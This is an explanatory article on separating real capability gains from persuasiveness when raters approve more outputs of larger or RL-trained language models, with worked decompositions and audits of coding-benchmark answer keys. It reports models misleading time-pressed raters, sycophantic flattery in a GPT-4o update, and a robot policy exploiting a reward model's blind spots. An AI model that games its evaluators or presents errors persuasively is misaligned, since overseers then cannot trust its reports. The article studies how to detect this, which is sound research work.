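# Separating capability gains from persuasiveness when rater approval rises with model size or RL training

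## What rising approval can and cannot show

Developers of large language models often judge them by asking people, called raters, to mark each output as acceptable or not. The approval rate is the share of outputs that raters accept as correct or good. Approval often rises when a developer makes a model larger or trains it longer on human feedback, and the rise naturally looks like improvement.

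Suppose a lab has a small policy and a large one, where a policy is a language model at a given size and point in training. Both answer the same 200 questions. Raters who do not know which policy wrote which answer approve 100 of the small policy's answers (50%) and 120 of the large policy's (60%). Nobody yet knows why approval rose. The large policy may answer more questions correctly. It may also write answers that raters find harder to fault, whether or not those answers are correct.

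OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations mostly looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began rolling it back three days later.

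### How raters enter the training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Training on human ratings comes afterwards. Later work usually starts from the account in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, had them write examples of good answers, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate them. Raters then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts.

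The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. The difference between two outputs' scores is the model's estimate of the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other, so if one output scores a point higher, the estimated chance that a rater prefers it is about 73%. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

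Raters don't need to read anything during that last stage, because the reward model stands in for them. If raters tended to prefer long answers, the reward model will probably have learned to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy will learn to write them. The data offer little protection against this because they usually don't record whether the preferred response was correct. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), such a dataset typically holds prompts, candidate responses and a label for the response the rater preferred.

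The starting model is the model that enters the RL stage. For Ouyang and colleagues, this was GPT-3 after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Some comparisons use the pretrained model instead, which can considerably change how large a gain appears.

### Why raters miss errors

Much of the problem is that raters have too little time to check answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, whose title states a disputed claim, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a passage averaging 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which is more than most people can read in that time. Raters of computer programs had ten minutes. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark's answer key averages 34, so a program can easily pass the raters' tests and fail the benchmark's.

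People in this position judge by what they can see quickly. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and reported being overwhelmed by the work. Even experts miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI judge of teaching videos and had experts check it. The experts caught 44% of the errors, and only 55% of the largest ones, while raising false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs.

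Tone can also affect how raters judge accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to write more or less assertively and had both crowdworkers and annotators they treated as experts mark the errors. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the less assertive answers than in the baseline, although the experts found fewer. The instruction to be less assertive also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the answers differed in content as well as tone.

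### Three explanations for one curve

Correctness is the share of outputs that are right by a standard the raters cannot influence, such as an answer key. The true-approval rate is the share of right answers that raters approve, and the false-approval rate is the share of wrong answers they approve. Approval can rise because of a change in any of these three quantities. The numbers below are invented and continue the 200-question example.

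| Policy | Right answers | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 70 (70%) | 30 (30%) | 50% |
| Large, if it gives more correct answers | 150 | 105 (70%) | 15 (30%) | 60% |
| Large, if its correct answers are easier to recognize | 100 | 90 (90%) | 30 (30%) | 60% |
| Large, if raters approve more of its wrong answers | 100 | 70 (70%) | 50 (50%) | 60% |

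All three versions of the large policy have the same approval rate, so they appear as the same point on a plot of approval against model size or training steps. Mixtures of the three can produce that point too. For example, approval would also reach 60% if the large policy got only 80 questions right and raters approved 56 of those answers and 64 of the 120 wrong ones.

An answer key would identify the policy that gives more correct answers, but it would not distinguish the other two. Both stay at 50% correctness, with an approval–correctness gap (approval rate minus correctness) of ten points. A developer would still want to know which of the two has become easier to check and which has become harder.

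Each explanation is supported by real cases. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert reports that the preference-training stage of the open Tülu 3 recipe improved mathematics and coding as well as chat. He also compares pairs of models before and after such a stage, and the later models mostly kept the same facts but put the definition first and added headings and numbered lists. A rater with three minutes is more likely to recognize a correct answer laid out that way, which is a real benefit even though the model has learned nothing new.

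The evidence that raters approve of bad answers is suggestive. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to above 80%, and misleading language also became more frequent. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. The fact that average ratings and misleading language rose together does not establish that the misleading language caused the higher ratings, though that is an obvious possibility.

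A higher false-approval rate can come from greater persuasiveness or from a change in the policy's error mix. Persuasiveness, in the strict sense, is the part of the rate due to how a policy argues for or presents a given wrong answer, with the task and the error held fixed. The error mix is the proportion of easy-to-spot and hard-to-spot errors among the policy's wrong outputs. For example, a policy might stop making arithmetic slips, which raters nearly always catch, but still occasionally misread questions, which raters often miss. Raters would then approve a larger share of its wrong outputs, even though it argues no better than before and makes fewer mistakes overall.

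### Size and reinforcement learning are separate axes

Before any rater is involved, pretraining gives a larger model different knowledge, skills and ways of going wrong from a smaller one. Larger models aren't always more correct. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested GPT-3 and other models of the time on 817 questions and found the larger ones less truthful. Those models are long out of date, but their tendency didn't come from training on rater preferences.

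RL takes a model of fixed size and optimizes it against raters or a model of them. Anything that reliably wins approval gets reinforced, whether that is a correct result, a clear layout or a confident tone. This is why worries about persuasion centre on RL. (Much RL now runs against a verifier instead, meaning an automatic judge such as a test suite. A policy can exploit that too, but what it exploits is then the verifier's blind spots.)

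Rater approval can rise without an improvement in truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But on questions from TruthfulQA, the same small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size that had not been fine-tuned. InstructGPT had presumably become much better at following instructions, which is a real gain, so the preference is not evidence of deception. Nor is it evidence about RL alone, because InstructGPT was trained on demonstrations as well as with RL, while the original GPT-3 received neither kind of training.

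Suppose a study compares a small model without RL, at 50% approval, with a large model after RL, at 70%. If the small model would have reached 68% with RL, then RL could account for nearly all of the rise. If it would have reached only 52%, then size probably accounts for most of the rise, unless RL helps large models much more than small ones. The study can't distinguish these cases because it didn't test the small model with RL or the large model without it.

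In published model families, size and training often change together. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, distinguish "scaling up" (more parameters, data and computation) from "shaping up" (fine-tuning, human feedback and filtering of outputs). Both change across OpenAI's GPT series, so to separate them they compared matched raw and shaped versions of other models, six pairs from the BLOOM family and three from LLaMA-2. This comparison isolates the effect of RL only partly, because the BLOOM pairs differ by supervised fine-tuning without RL, and the LLaMA-2 pairs differ by RL together with several other steps.

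These findings make it harder to attribute skill to size and persuasiveness to RL. Shaped models avoided questions far less often than raw ones and gave wrong answers far more often, but wrong answers also became considerably more common with scale among the raw models. A rater will reject an output that doesn't answer the question but may well accept a plausible wrong answer, so approval of failed outputs could rise with size before any training on ratings. It is hard to tell whether that happened here, because the main results report how often people accepted wrong answers by question difficulty, not by model.

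### Proxy and gold reward, best-of-n, KL distance

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the gold reward is the score that represents what developers want. If a reward model gives extra points for length, a policy can raise its proxy reward by padding its answers, while its gold reward, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, doesn't change. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy reward so far that the gold reward levels off or falls.

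*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one large reward model in place of human raters. That model's scores served as the gold reward, and smaller reward models trained on its labels served as proxies. As policies were optimized against a proxy, the gold reward rose and then fell, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for policies of two sizes. But the gold reward stands for what raters prefer, so it does not measure correctness. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a companion piece on the mathematics, acknowledges that human preferences can themselves miss what matters but sets the issue aside. That issue is central to a study of persuasion, which has to treat approval as a proxy and correctness as the gold standard.

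The simplest way to optimize a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one that scores highest. With n = 4, the reward model might score the answers at 0.2, 1.1, 0.7 and −0.3, and the user would see only the one that scored 1.1. This changes which outputs reach the user without changing the policy.

KL distance, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a trained policy's outputs have moved from those of its starting model. For a trained policy π and a starting model π₀, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y that the trained policy produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a starting model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time and the trained policy does so 90% of the time, the distance is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. For best-of-n, the formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n,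 which gives about 0.64 nats for n = 4. KL distance does not measure whether the outputs became more truthful or more persuasive.

### What a study has to deliver

A good study should measure correctness, the true-approval rate and the false-approval rate for every policy, with enough ratings behind each figure to distinguish a change from noise. It should also test small and large models both with and without the RL stage, so that researchers can attribute a change to size or to RL.

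Four controls make this possible:

- Fix the tasks, the answer key and the raters, so that every policy faces the same questions and the same standard of judgment.
- Measure capability without the raters, for instance by running programs against a full set of hidden tests.
- Compare policies at equal KL distance, each from its own starting model, so that a difference between sizes isn't really a difference in how far training has moved them.
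- Subtract what the starting model could already do on the same tasks, so that RL gets no credit for skills that were there before it.

If the false-approval rate still rises under these controls, the policy may be presenting its errors more persuasively or making errors that are harder to spot. Distinguishing the two requires a separate experiment in which raters see the same error presented in different ways.

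## Splitting a rise in approval into correctness and rater error

An approved answer is either a right answer that a rater recognized or a wrong answer that a rater let through. Write c for correctness, t for the true-approval rate and f for the false-approval rate. The approval rate A is then:

A = c·t + (1 − c)·f

The first term is the share of outputs that are right and approved, and the second is the share that are wrong and approved. The identity holds for any policy and any group of raters, whatever their reasons for approving. Epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to verifiers, specifically language models that grade other models' answers.

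The following numbers are invented. A small and a large policy answer the same 400 questions, and raters judge every answer.

| | Small policy | Large policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (c) | 200 (0.50) | 260 (0.65) |
| Right answers approved (t) | 160 (0.80) | 221 (0.85) |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 140 |
| Wrong answers approved (f) | 80 (0.40) | 70 (0.50) |
| All answers approved (A) | 240 (0.60) | 291 (0.7275) |

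Approval rose by 0.1275 because the large policy is right more often and raters approve a larger share of both its right and its wrong answers. The next step is to work out how much each of these three changes contributed.

### Dividing the rise into three parts

The difficulty is that the quantities multiply each other. An extra right answer adds more to approval when raters are good at recognizing right answers, so the effect of a change in c depends on whether one uses the small policy's t or the large policy's. The usual solution is to take the average of the two. With subscript 1 for the small policy and 2 for the large one:

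c₂t₂ − c₁t₁ = (c₂ − c₁) × (t₁ + t₂)/2 + (t₂ − t₁) × (c₁ + c₂)/2

If you multiply out the right-hand side, the mixed terms c₂t₁ and c₁t₂ cancel and the left-hand side remains, so the split is exact. The same step works for (1 − c)·f. Collecting the terms gives the change in approval, where Δ means the large policy's value minus the small policy's and "mean" is the average over the two policies:

ΔA = Δc × (mean t − mean f) + Δt × mean c + Δf × (1 − mean c)

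| Source of the rise | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| More right answers | 0.15 | 0.825 − 0.45 = 0.375 | 0.05625 |
| Better recognition of right answers | 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.02875 |
| More approval of wrong answers | 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.0425 |
| Total | | | 0.1275 |

The gain in correctness therefore accounts for about 0.056 of the rise in approval, better recognition of right answers for 0.029, and more approval of wrong answers for 0.043, a third of the total. Correctness rose by 0.15 but contributes much less than that to approval, because raters would have approved many of the replaced wrong answers anyway. On average, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of approval only from 0.45 to 0.825.

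The method comes from demography. Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 to compare rates, such as death rates, between two populations. One population may have a higher death rate because it is older, or because people of the same age die at a higher rate. Here right and wrong answers take the place of age groups, and approval takes the place of death. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives her formula with the same average weights for any number of categories, and shows that it is a special case of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a regression method that economists use to study wage gaps. Kitagawa's version needs only the rates, not the individual records, so a reader can apply it to any published study that reports c, t and f for each policy.

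Averaging the two policies' values is a convention, and other weights give different results. With the small policy's values as weights, more approval of wrong answers contributes 0.050, but the three parts add up to 0.135, which is more than the actual rise. With the large policy's values, it contributes 0.035, and the parts add up to 0.120, which is less than the rise. Kitagawa also had a version that reports the difference as a separate interaction term. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for demographers, leaves interactions out because additive parts are easier to interpret. That seems right for a headline figure, but a careful study would also report the range, here 0.035 to 0.050.

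The manual also warns against confusing this kind of split with a regression. Race might strongly predict whether a person is poor, even if a change in a country's racial composition explains almost none of the change in its poverty rate between two years. Similarly, a study can find that raters approve right answers far more often than wrong ones without showing whether a change in correctness raised approval.

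### Why the approval–correctness gap misleads

The gap between approval and correctness can shrink even as raters approve a larger share of wrong answers. In the example, the gap falls from 0.10 for the small policy to 0.0775 for the large one, while the share of wrong answers that raters approve rises from 40% to 50%. Someone who looked only at the gap would probably conclude that raters were getting harder to fool.

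Substituting the identity for A explains this:

A − c = (1 − c)·f − c·(1 − t)

The gap between approval and correctness is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, minus the share that are right but rejected. Both are rater errors, and they offset each other in the gap. Suppose a policy gets 200 of 300 questions right, and raters make errors at the same rates as they did on the small policy's answers. They reject 40 right answers and approve 40 wrong ones, so approval equals correctness and the gap is zero, although the raters misjudged 80 of the 300 answers.

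The cancellation also means the gap can grow when raters improve. If the small policy's right answers became easier to recognize and t rose from 0.80 to 0.90, with nothing else changing, the gap would grow from 0.10 to 0.15. The raters would make 100 mistakes instead of 120, but 80 of those 100 would favor the policy.

The gap between approval and correctness also depends on correctness itself. Only wrong answers can push approval above correctness, and a better policy gives fewer of them. If a policy is right 98% of the time, the gap can't exceed two percentage points, even if raters accept every wrong answer. With t and f fixed, the gap falls linearly as correctness rises, from f when every answer is wrong to −(1 − t) when every answer is right, which is negative unless raters accept every right answer. Lee and colleagues give the example of a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers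 and rejects 10% of right ones. Its verdicts overstate accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understate it above that.

In the invented example, the higher correctness alone would have cut the gap to 0.01 if raters had kept approving right and wrong answers at the small policy's rates. The changes in t and f raised it to 0.0775, but the gap still fell overall because the gain in correctness had the larger effect.

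The gap is still useful to anyone who reports approval as if it were accuracy, because it is the amount by which approval overstates correctness. The number of approved wrong answers fell from 80 to 70, and the share of approved answers that are wrong fell from 33% to 24%, so a user who relies on approved answers is better off with the large policy. But only f shows that raters are more likely to approve a given wrong answer when it comes from the large policy.

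### Measuring the raters' error rates for each policy

If t and f are known, the identity can be solved for correctness: c = (A − f)/(t − f). Lee and colleagues use this formula to correct a verifier's verdicts. They estimate t and f from a smaller set of answers whose true labels they know, and assume that t and f are the same in both sets.

Using one policy's f for another assumes that raters are equally likely to miss an error whichever policy made it, which is what a study of persuasion needs to test. In the invented example, correcting the large policy's approval with the small policy's rates gives (0.7275 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40), or about 0.82. The true figure is 0.65, so the corrected estimate is further off than the raw approval of 0.7275.

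Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind in real data. Two language models verified answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate by the key, but the verifiers' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting with one set of error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. On mathematics, where the verifiers' error rates for Gemma and Qwen were more alike, the two models were practically tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind.

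Fiedler tracks t − f, which statisticians call Youden's J. It measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and its average over the two policies is the weight on correctness in the split above. One of his verifiers had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. With a J of 0.09 for both policies, even a 15-point gain in correctness would raise approval by less than 1.5 points. People may fail differently from these verifiers, but there is no good reason to assume that human error rates are constant across policies. A study should therefore estimate t and f from each policy's outputs, and it needs enough wrong outputs from the better policy to estimate f precisely.

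### Preferences between two outputs

Raters often choose between two outputs instead of approving one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which they prefer the policy's output to an opponent's. If one output in every pair is truly better, the same identity holds for the win rate, where c is the share of pairs in which the policy's output is better, t is the share of those pairs that it wins, and f is the share of the remaining pairs that it wins.

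Lee and colleagues apply their correction to win rates on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They treat the users' votes as the truth and correct a verifier's choices towards them. That makes sense for testing a verifier, but it would be circular in a study of persuasion, which tests human judgment and so needs a separate source of truth.

An answer key can supply it, but then many pairs have no better output. Suppose the large and small policies from the example compete directly on the same questions. These numbers are again invented:

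| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Raters prefer the large policy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the large policy is right | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Both are right | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both are wrong | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Only the small policy is right | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The large policy wins 65.5% of the pairs overall, but the answer key can't be used to pick a winner in 65% of them. The closest counterpart to a false approval is a win for a wrong answer over a right one. The large policy's wrong answers beat the small policy's right ones in 40% of such pairs, compared with 20% when the roles are reversed. This is a warning sign, although the two figures come from different questions. Pairs in which both answers are wrong are harder to interpret, because raters may prefer the large policy's answer either because it is more convincing or because it is closer to being right.

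If the goal is to explain a rise in win rate, both policies should face the same opponent on the same questions. Kitagawa's formula then works with four categories instead of two. It multiplies each change in a category's share by the average win rate in that category, multiplies each change in win rate by the category's average share, and adds up the results.

### Graded quality

Essays, summaries and long programs are rarely just right or wrong. If experts or hidden tests can sort outputs into several quality levels, the overall approval rate is the sum, over levels, of the share of outputs at each level times the approval rate at that level. Approval can then rise because outputs move to better levels or because raters approve a larger share of the outputs at a given level. The worrying case is a higher approval rate at the low levels.

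Where one draws the lines between levels can change the result a great deal. In the example with 400 questions, some wrong answers might be nearly right and others badly wrong, with raters approving 70% of the nearly right ones and 20% of the badly wrong ones, whichever policy wrote them. If 40% of the small policy's wrong answers are nearly right, its f is 0.40. If 60% of the large policy's are, its f is 0.50. These are the same rates as before, but with three levels, the 0.043 that came from more approval of wrong answers moves into the part due to better quality, which rises from 0.056 to 0.099. A study of graded work should fix its levels before anyone sees the ratings and report whether the result holds under a finer grading.

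When raters give scores instead of verdicts, the regression version suits the data better. It regresses the raters' scores on an independent measure of quality, separately for each policy. The difference in average score between policies then splits into a part due to better outputs and a part due to raters scoring outputs of the same measured quality differently. Oaxaca and Sierminska stress that Kitagawa's original method doesn't extend to such data by itself.

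### A rise in f still needs an explanation

The split shows where approval rose, but it doesn't show whether the 0.043 due to f came from the large policy becoming more persuasive or from a change in its mix of errors.

Labor economics has a version of this problem. In 1973 Oaxaca split the wage difference between men and women into a part due to their measured characteristics and a remainder, which he interpreted as the effect of discrimination. But characteristics that affect wages and are missing from the data can also contribute to the remainder. In a rating study, the missing characteristic is usually the kind of error in each wrong answer. The part due to f is best read as an upper limit on what greater persuasiveness could have added to approval, provided that no other change lowered f at the same time.

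### A robot that learned the task and an error together

In a recent robotics experiment, the same training produced both real improvement and a growing failure. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm's control policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The training signal came from Robometer, a reward model that uses images of an attempt to estimate the probability that it succeeded. The researchers measured actual outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer had no access to.

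Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open, which the researchers call a wrong-object failure. Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. When the researchers instead trained the same starting policy on the simulator's measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The policy could learn the task without making this error more often, so the increase under Robometer came from its reward.

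Robometer scored a random success by the initial policy above a random failure about 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to mark down. When it compared a success with a wrong-object failure, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The initial policy's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Luo and colleagues argue that mild optimization makes an outcome more common when its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored well above that level, so both became more common, replacing attempts that accomplished nothing, even though wrong-object failures scored slightly lower than successes.

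The same accounting applies to Robometer's scores. The averages imply that the remaining failures scored about 0.18. At these scores, the shift in outcomes would raise the mean score by about 0.09, with the extra successes and the extra wrong-object failures contributing about equally. The measured rise was 0.137, so most of it came from the change in what the robot did. Robometer was frozen throughout. Its average score for failures would have risen even if its score for each kind of failure had stayed the same, because wrong-object failures, which scored higher than the others, went from about a sixth of all failures to about a third. The equivalent for a language model would be a change in the error mix, not greater persuasiveness.

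On a second task, stacking a named cube on a block, the researchers predicted before training which of three arrangements would produce the problem. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. This advance prediction supports their explanation much better than a fit to the drawer results would. The drawer result also held on a physical robot. It failed by choosing the wrong object in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

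These experiments used no human raters, so they can't establish how often human approval rewards errors in the same way. They do show that a rise in correctness, even one measured independently of the judge, is not evidence that training left the judge's blind spots unexploited. The rise in correctness also may not last. In a more restricted setup, training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the policy. When one run in that setup pushed much harder towards the top-scoring attempts, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

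## Fixing the tasks, the answer key and the raters

A study can compare false-approval rates across policies only if nothing else differs between them. If the large policy's answers go to more tired raters, or face a stricter answer key, f can rise even though the answers are no more convincing. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose one set of items for all policies. Check that each item contains what the policy needs to answer it and what a rater needs to judge the answer.
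2. Settle the right answers by tests, proofs or experts with no time limit.
3. Collect answers from every policy, use them to audit the key, and freeze the items and the key before anyone sees a rating.
4. Have raters judge the answers in random order, under fixed conditions, without knowing which policy wrote them.
5. If the ratings stretch over months, have the current raters judge a constant set of old answers again.

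### Choosing the items

Some tasks leave out information the model needs to succeed. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects, the model gets a description of a problem and the existing code, and must write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Many valid fixes fail for that reason alone, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Reading tasks can have the same flaw. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, most of the passages given to the policy had been cut too short to contain the answer, according to the critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*.

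A simple check is to give a few experts exactly the text the policy will get and drop any item they can't answer. Raters also need the material, such as the full passage or a way to run the program, even if the study deliberately gives them too little time to use all of it. Without the material they can only guess, and f then mostly measures how willing they are to guess "correct".

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but a policy that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time and may invent an argument for a lucky guess. A rater who sensibly rejects that argument lowers t. The options also limit the mistakes a policy can make, so policies are easier to compare but the results are less like ordinary use.

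Free-form answers allow any mistake, but the marking software has to recognize a correct answer in any form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic verifiers. When rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these were rejected because of language, formatting or notation.

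The items must also be hard enough that the largest policy makes enough errors to estimate f. A policy that is right 95% of the time gives only 20 wrong answers on 400 items. Keeping only the items that strong models fail raises the error rate, but it also selects items with a wrong answer key, because a correct answer to those items is marked as a failure.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect using 50,000 images that other researchers had relabeled from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% were. Only 11% of those images were correctly labeled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognized, which is what someone using such a filter would want.

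Choosing items that the largest policy fails would also bias the comparison against it, because the selection would favor items it failed by chance without doing the same for the small policy. It is better to judge difficulty by a measure from outside the study, such as how often students get a question wrong, and to audit the hardest items most closely.

### Settling the right answers

Hidden tests are the usual answer key for programs, but they cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. A formal proof covers every input, but it establishes only the formal statement, which somebody has to translate correctly from the original question. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including statements that were trivially true or that nobody could prove.

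For many open questions, such as requests for advice or a summary, only experts can supply the answer key, and a persuasive answer can fool them too. If they read a policy's argument before deciding, they may mark a wrong answer as correct in the key, and the study will then count a rater's mistaken approval as correct. Experts should therefore write down the answer, or the points a good answer must get right, before they see any policy's output.

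Even careful experts disagree about labels. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in labeling satellite images. If a study treats such labels as the truth, its false-approval rate measures how often raters disagree with the experts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about automatic judges. Two experts should answer each item independently, and the study should drop items on which they can't agree.

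### How a faulty key creates a trend

Suppose the key marks 5% of right answers wrong and never accepts a wrong one. Raters approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whichever policy wrote them. Two policies each answer 4,000 questions (invented numbers again):

| | Policy right 50% of the time | Policy right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 200 |
| Of these, approved | 800 | 80 |
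| Right answers that the key marks wrong | 100 | 190 |
| Of these, approved | 90 | 171 |
| All answers that the key marks wrong | 2,100 | 390 |
| Of these, approved (measured f) | 890 (42%) | 251 (64%) |

The measured f rises from 0.42 to 0.64, which looks like a large gain in persuasiveness, but the raters treat both policies in exactly the same way. The stronger policy makes so few real errors that nearly half of the answers marked wrong are right answers the key has rejected. Raters approve most of those, as they should. With e for the share of right answers that the key rejects:

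measured f = [(1 − c)·f + c·e·t] / [(1 − c) + c·e]

The same thing happens in medicine when researchers judge a new test against an imperfect reference test, with the disease in the role that right answers have here. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) shows that the more common a disease is, the more such a comparison understates how often the new test correctly clears healthy patients.

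The answer key needs to be much more accurate when the policy is strong. To keep the measured f within two percentage points of the true 0.40, the key could reject about one in 24 right answers from the policy that is right half the time, but only one in 450 from the policy that is right 95% of the time.

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives formulas that recover the true rates if one knows how often the reference is wrong. For a strong policy, that error rate must be known very precisely. If a study put e at 4% or 6% instead of 5%, the corrected f for the weaker policy would be 0.41 or 0.39, a harmless difference, but for the stronger policy it would be 0.48 or 0.27.

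Finding the mistakes is safer. In the example, experts should review all 390 answers from the stronger policy that the key marks wrong, without knowing what the raters decided. If they reviewed only the 251 that look suspicious because raters approved them, they would find 171 right answers but miss another 19 that raters had rejected. Those 19 would still count as wrong, and f would come out at 80 out of 219, or 0.37.

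A key can also accept wrong answers, for instance when a program passes tests that are too weak. This lowers the measured f if raters tend to approve the same programs. Suppose raters approve 40 of 100 wrong programs, so the true f is 40%. If 30 of the 100 pass the tests and raters approve 24 of those, then raters approve only 16 of the 70 programs that the key marks wrong, and the measured f is 23%. Such overlap is likely because raters who try a few simple inputs will miss many of the errors that a short list of tests misses. If larger policies make more errors of this kind, a weak key could hide a real rise in f.

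### Two coding benchmarks with faulty keys

SWE-bench Verified came from a 2024 audit in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. For a second audit, published in February 2026, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the problem description didn't specify.

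That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 have no faults. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for most of the roughly 95 failures. A faulty problem may still accept some right answers, so the 16% is not the e in the formula. But it is a high share of faulty problems when the answer key needs to reject no more than one right answer in 450.

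OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and found 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). The engineers looked only at flagged tasks, so their count leaves out any faults the filter missed. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a change of this kind makes a faulty key produce a false trend in f.

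Some SWE-bench Pro tasks had the opposite fault, tests that let incomplete fixes pass. SWE-bench Verified has this problem too. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for it, which rejected about a fifth of the leading AI agents' fixes that the original tests had passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the stronger tests are right, 37.8% of that agent's fixes were wrong, and the original tests had passed 44% of those.

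Stronger tests can also reject correct answers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 problems, because those tests depended on details of the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi cite another coding benchmark where extended tests rejected programs that had passed before, but only about half of those programs were wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that an adversarial audit overturned 26.8% of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. But the audit counted a fix as wrong if any new test could distinguish it from the reference solution, so it may have rejected some fixes over harmless differences.

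### Auditing the key in both directions

*RoboBugBench* (2026) criticizes the original review of SWE-bench Verified for checking only whether tests reject valid fixes. An audit should sample answers the key accepts and answers it rejects, from every policy.

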